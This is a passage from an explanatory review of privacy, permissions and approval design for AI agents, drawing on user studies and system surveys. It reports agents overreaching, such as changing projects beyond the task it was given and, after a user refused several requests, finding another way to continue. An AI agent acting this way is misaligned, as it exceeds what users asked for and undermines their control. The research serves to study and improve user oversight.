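| Model reviews actions first (44 people) | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User sets rules in advance (35 people) | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Even people who saw every action let through about four in ten of the unrequested ones. The session took about 11 minutes, so fatigue from months of use can't explain this. The model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people then approved 46% of them. Each approval request described the action without pointing out that the user hadn't asked for it. Adding this information would be an easy change to test.

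Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which Yan counts as overreach because nobody had asked for it. No real money or data was at stake, so people may have been more relaxed than at home.

### Why advance rules did worse

Yan had expected rules set in advance to protect people better, and in the beta-delta model they should. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule.

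Before the simulated day, participants judged several examples of what an agent might do. The rule-setting group later received 56 requests to approve actions that they hadn't asked for and had said an agent should never take, and they approved 24 of them. Present bias can make people drop a plan when the time comes, but it is a poor explanation here because approving an imaginary purchase gave them no immediate benefit. They may have found the action more reasonable once they saw it in context.

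It is unclear why people who set rules approved more than those who decided every action. Chance alone was unlikely to produce such a large difference between these two groups, but the difference from the model-review group was less certain. Yan also added people to the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended. The result was similar without them, but the group then had only 16 people.

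The choice of "ask" is easier to understand, because the categories were broad and people didn't know what requests would come. A rule of "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride they wanted. Choosing "ask" kept their options open, which a commitment device like "never" would not have done. A designer who offers "ask" as a cautious middle option should show users how often it will interrupt them and what sort of decisions it will leave to them.

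Choosing "Always allow" saves the user from deciding again, but it also covers situations that the user never imagined, as Matt Robb discovered when Muse gave a buyer his address. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but its task didn't include.

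### Narrower rules and a chance to undo

Yan suggests letting users set rules by recipient, amount, purpose or type of data, which would be more useful than choosing "always", "ask" or "never" for a whole category. The user with the inbox might let the agent label messages freely and send replies to her sister, but require approval before it writes to anyone new. For a reversible action, the agent could show a short countdown, go ahead unless she cancels, and offer an undo button afterwards. Yan proposes these measures but did not test them.

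Salerno and colleagues found that when practitioners made decisions, they considered whether they could undo an action. One interviewee was wary of requests to delete files and kept backups to recover from mistakes. The researchers recommend that a request state whether and how the user can undo the action, and that tools require extra confirmation for irreversible actions. Designers should treat sending personal data as irreversible, even if the assistant can delete its own copy of the message.

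Narrow permission rules take effort to write. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system of the same name that lets a user type a sentence, such as a request to give the agent access to her July calendar. A language model turns this into an exact permission, which she can check and change. This could cut setup from minutes to seconds, but she still has to notice if the model has misunderstood her. When the agent works in a browser, the system hides any part of the page that the agent has no permission to see, while the user still sees everything.

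How well a rule protects users also depends on how well it is enforced. Many of the systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed enforce permissions with fixed checks, which are more predictable than an AI model's judgement and harder to trick with hidden instructions. Others focus on reducing the user's effort or defining permissions precisely. None of the 21 systems fully achieves all three goals, although Michael and Roesner think it is technically possible.

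A user who says no to an agent may be objecting to one method or to the result it leads to. When an interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and found another way to continue. This may help if the user objected only to the method, but someone who refuses to let an agent open her password file probably doesn't want it to get into the account some other way. The researchers suggest letting users choose between refusing a single action and ruling out anything that would require their password.

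### Assistants that make privacy choices for the user

If people are too tired or impatient to make these decisions, an AI system could make some of them. Wu and colleagues built a model that predicts whether a user would share a piece of data, based on her past choices and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when limited to its highest-confidence predictions. With no record of the user's own choices, it was right 66.9% of the time. Adding her decisions on only one to four tasks improved this by 10.8%.

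A model that accurately predicts what people will share can still make bad decisions for them, because if they share too much, it will too. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so designers should not treat it as a lasting preference. Because of present bias, a model that learns from what a user does in the moment will also copy the impatient choices she had planned to avoid. It would be safer to learn from choices she makes ahead of time and to ask her occasionally whether they still suit her. The choices in Wu and colleagues' study were partly of this kind, since participants were training an assistant for later use and had no task of their own waiting.

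*Personalised privacy assistants* are programs that learn someone's privacy preferences and apply them to settings and consent requests. In *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025) discussed a hypothetical assistant with 11 experts, mostly legal scholars, and 26 potential users from the law faculty of a Dutch university. Both groups liked that it could save time on cookie banners and privacy policies. They thought it could make finer distinctions than a person and would be harder to manipulate.

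The experts worried that people might become so dependent on such assistants that they could no longer realistically go without one. They also feared that a commercial provider could nudge users towards choices that suited the company. Some users with legal training doubted that consent given by an assistant would be valid under European data-protection law. Participants from all groups also saw risks in a government-run assistant, including paternalism and surveillance.

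Users also wanted to approve the assistant's decisions and be able to override them. If they had to approve every decision, the assistant would bring back the interruptions it was supposed to remove. Regular reports and an easy way to reverse decisions would be a reasonable compromise, but only for decisions that can be reversed. None of the participants had used a working assistant, so what they found acceptable in principle may differ from what they would put up with every day.

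Xu and colleagues argue that privacy assistants need some friction, meaning small obstacles that make people stop and think. If everything happens automatically, users may never work out what they want. The beta-delta model suggests adding extra steps before users share sensitive data, such as a passport scan sent to a new company, because the pause might prevent a mistake. Extra steps before refusing would discourage people from protecting themselves.

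### Protecting people who want to take the risk

An assistant that refuses a pasted password overrules what the user wants at that moment. The user may have a good reason for sharing it, such as a site that offers no way to grant limited access or an account that contains nothing important. For a recipe site, a refusal would be annoying and do little good. For a main e-mail account or a bank, the possible damage is much greater, and some of it would fall on other people. A designer could make the assistant refuse passwords for those accounts by default and let users change the setting.

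A present-biased user might loosen a limit on her AI assistant as soon as it got in her way. One solution is to let her tighten a limit immediately but make her wait a day to loosen it. Suppose switching off a refusal would save her ten minutes now and cause harm that feels as bad as losing nine minutes. She would switch it off if the change took effect immediately. If it took effect tomorrow, the saving would feel like only six minutes, so she would leave the limit in place. A patient user who had thought the change through would also have to wait, perhaps when she urgently needed an account. Designers should therefore let users choose the delay for themselves, and should test whether anyone does.

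Protecting users' data can also make an assistant less useful. An assistant with access to someone's calendar, messages and credit card can rearrange a whole trip when a flight is cancelled, while one that sees only the calendar can just warn them that they will miss a meeting. A company that limits its assistant's access may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't. Granting access only for a particular task reduces this conflict, because the assistant can use the credit card for this trip without keeping it afterwards. Some conflict remains, because part of an assistant's value comes from noticing connections that nobody asked it to look for.

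The company that makes the assistant may also profit from the data. In Abrardi and colleagues' model, such a company makes refusing difficult for the users with the strongest present bias. Xu and colleagues' participants strongly distrusted large technology companies as providers of privacy assistants, yet some concluded that only private companies had the resources to build good ones. They wanted European law and outside oversight to constrain those companies. The experts preferred a free public service, while the users leaned towards paid assistants with a free basic version. Charging users gives a company another source of income but doesn't stop it from selling data.

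Keeping passwords with a separate company also divides power between two companies, because the agent's maker no longer holds the passwords. But 1Password earns money from people who use its vault, so it benefits if they feel safe letting agents into more accounts.

### Withdrawing access and deleting data

Cofone, who thinks uncertainty is a bigger problem than temptation, recommends transparency and reversibility over nudges. This approach avoids deciding for people how much privacy they should want. Someone who can't estimate a risk can try an assistant, see what it does and change her mind. But a naive user may keep putting off withdrawing access, so reversibility will help her more if access also expires automatically.

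Transparency also has limits. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what their agents had done, but 42.1% sometimes skipped or cut short reviewing an agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information. A short list of the accounts an agent has opened and the people it has contacted would probably be more useful than a complete log. People can also feel in control without being well protected. Yan's participants reported similarly high control under all three designs, and the students in Brandimarte and colleagues' experiments disclosed more when they felt in control.

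Withdrawing access can be difficult. Only six of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but reopening an old one restored it. In *AC4A*, the problem is overlapping permissions. If one permission covers October and another covers the whole autumn, the agent can still read October's appointments after the user removes the first. A single page showing everything an agent can still access would make these remaining permissions easier to find.

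Ending access also doesn't remove what the agent has already collected. Zhou and Zhang note that stored results can remain after an agent loses access to their source, and that a second agent may continue with work the first one gave it. The control for withdrawing access should therefore also stop unfinished tasks and delete stored copies. Users in Xu and colleagues' study wanted a "kill switch" that would quickly carry out their deletion requests. Such a switch could ask other companies to delete data they had received, but it could not undo disclosures to people, such as a stranger who had learned the user's address.

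The amount of access an assistant has at the start therefore matters. If the user with the inbox first shares one folder and adds others when a task needs them, an early mistake exposes only that folder. Starting small also makes her procrastination less dangerous, because if she never changes the settings, the assistant still has access to only one folder.
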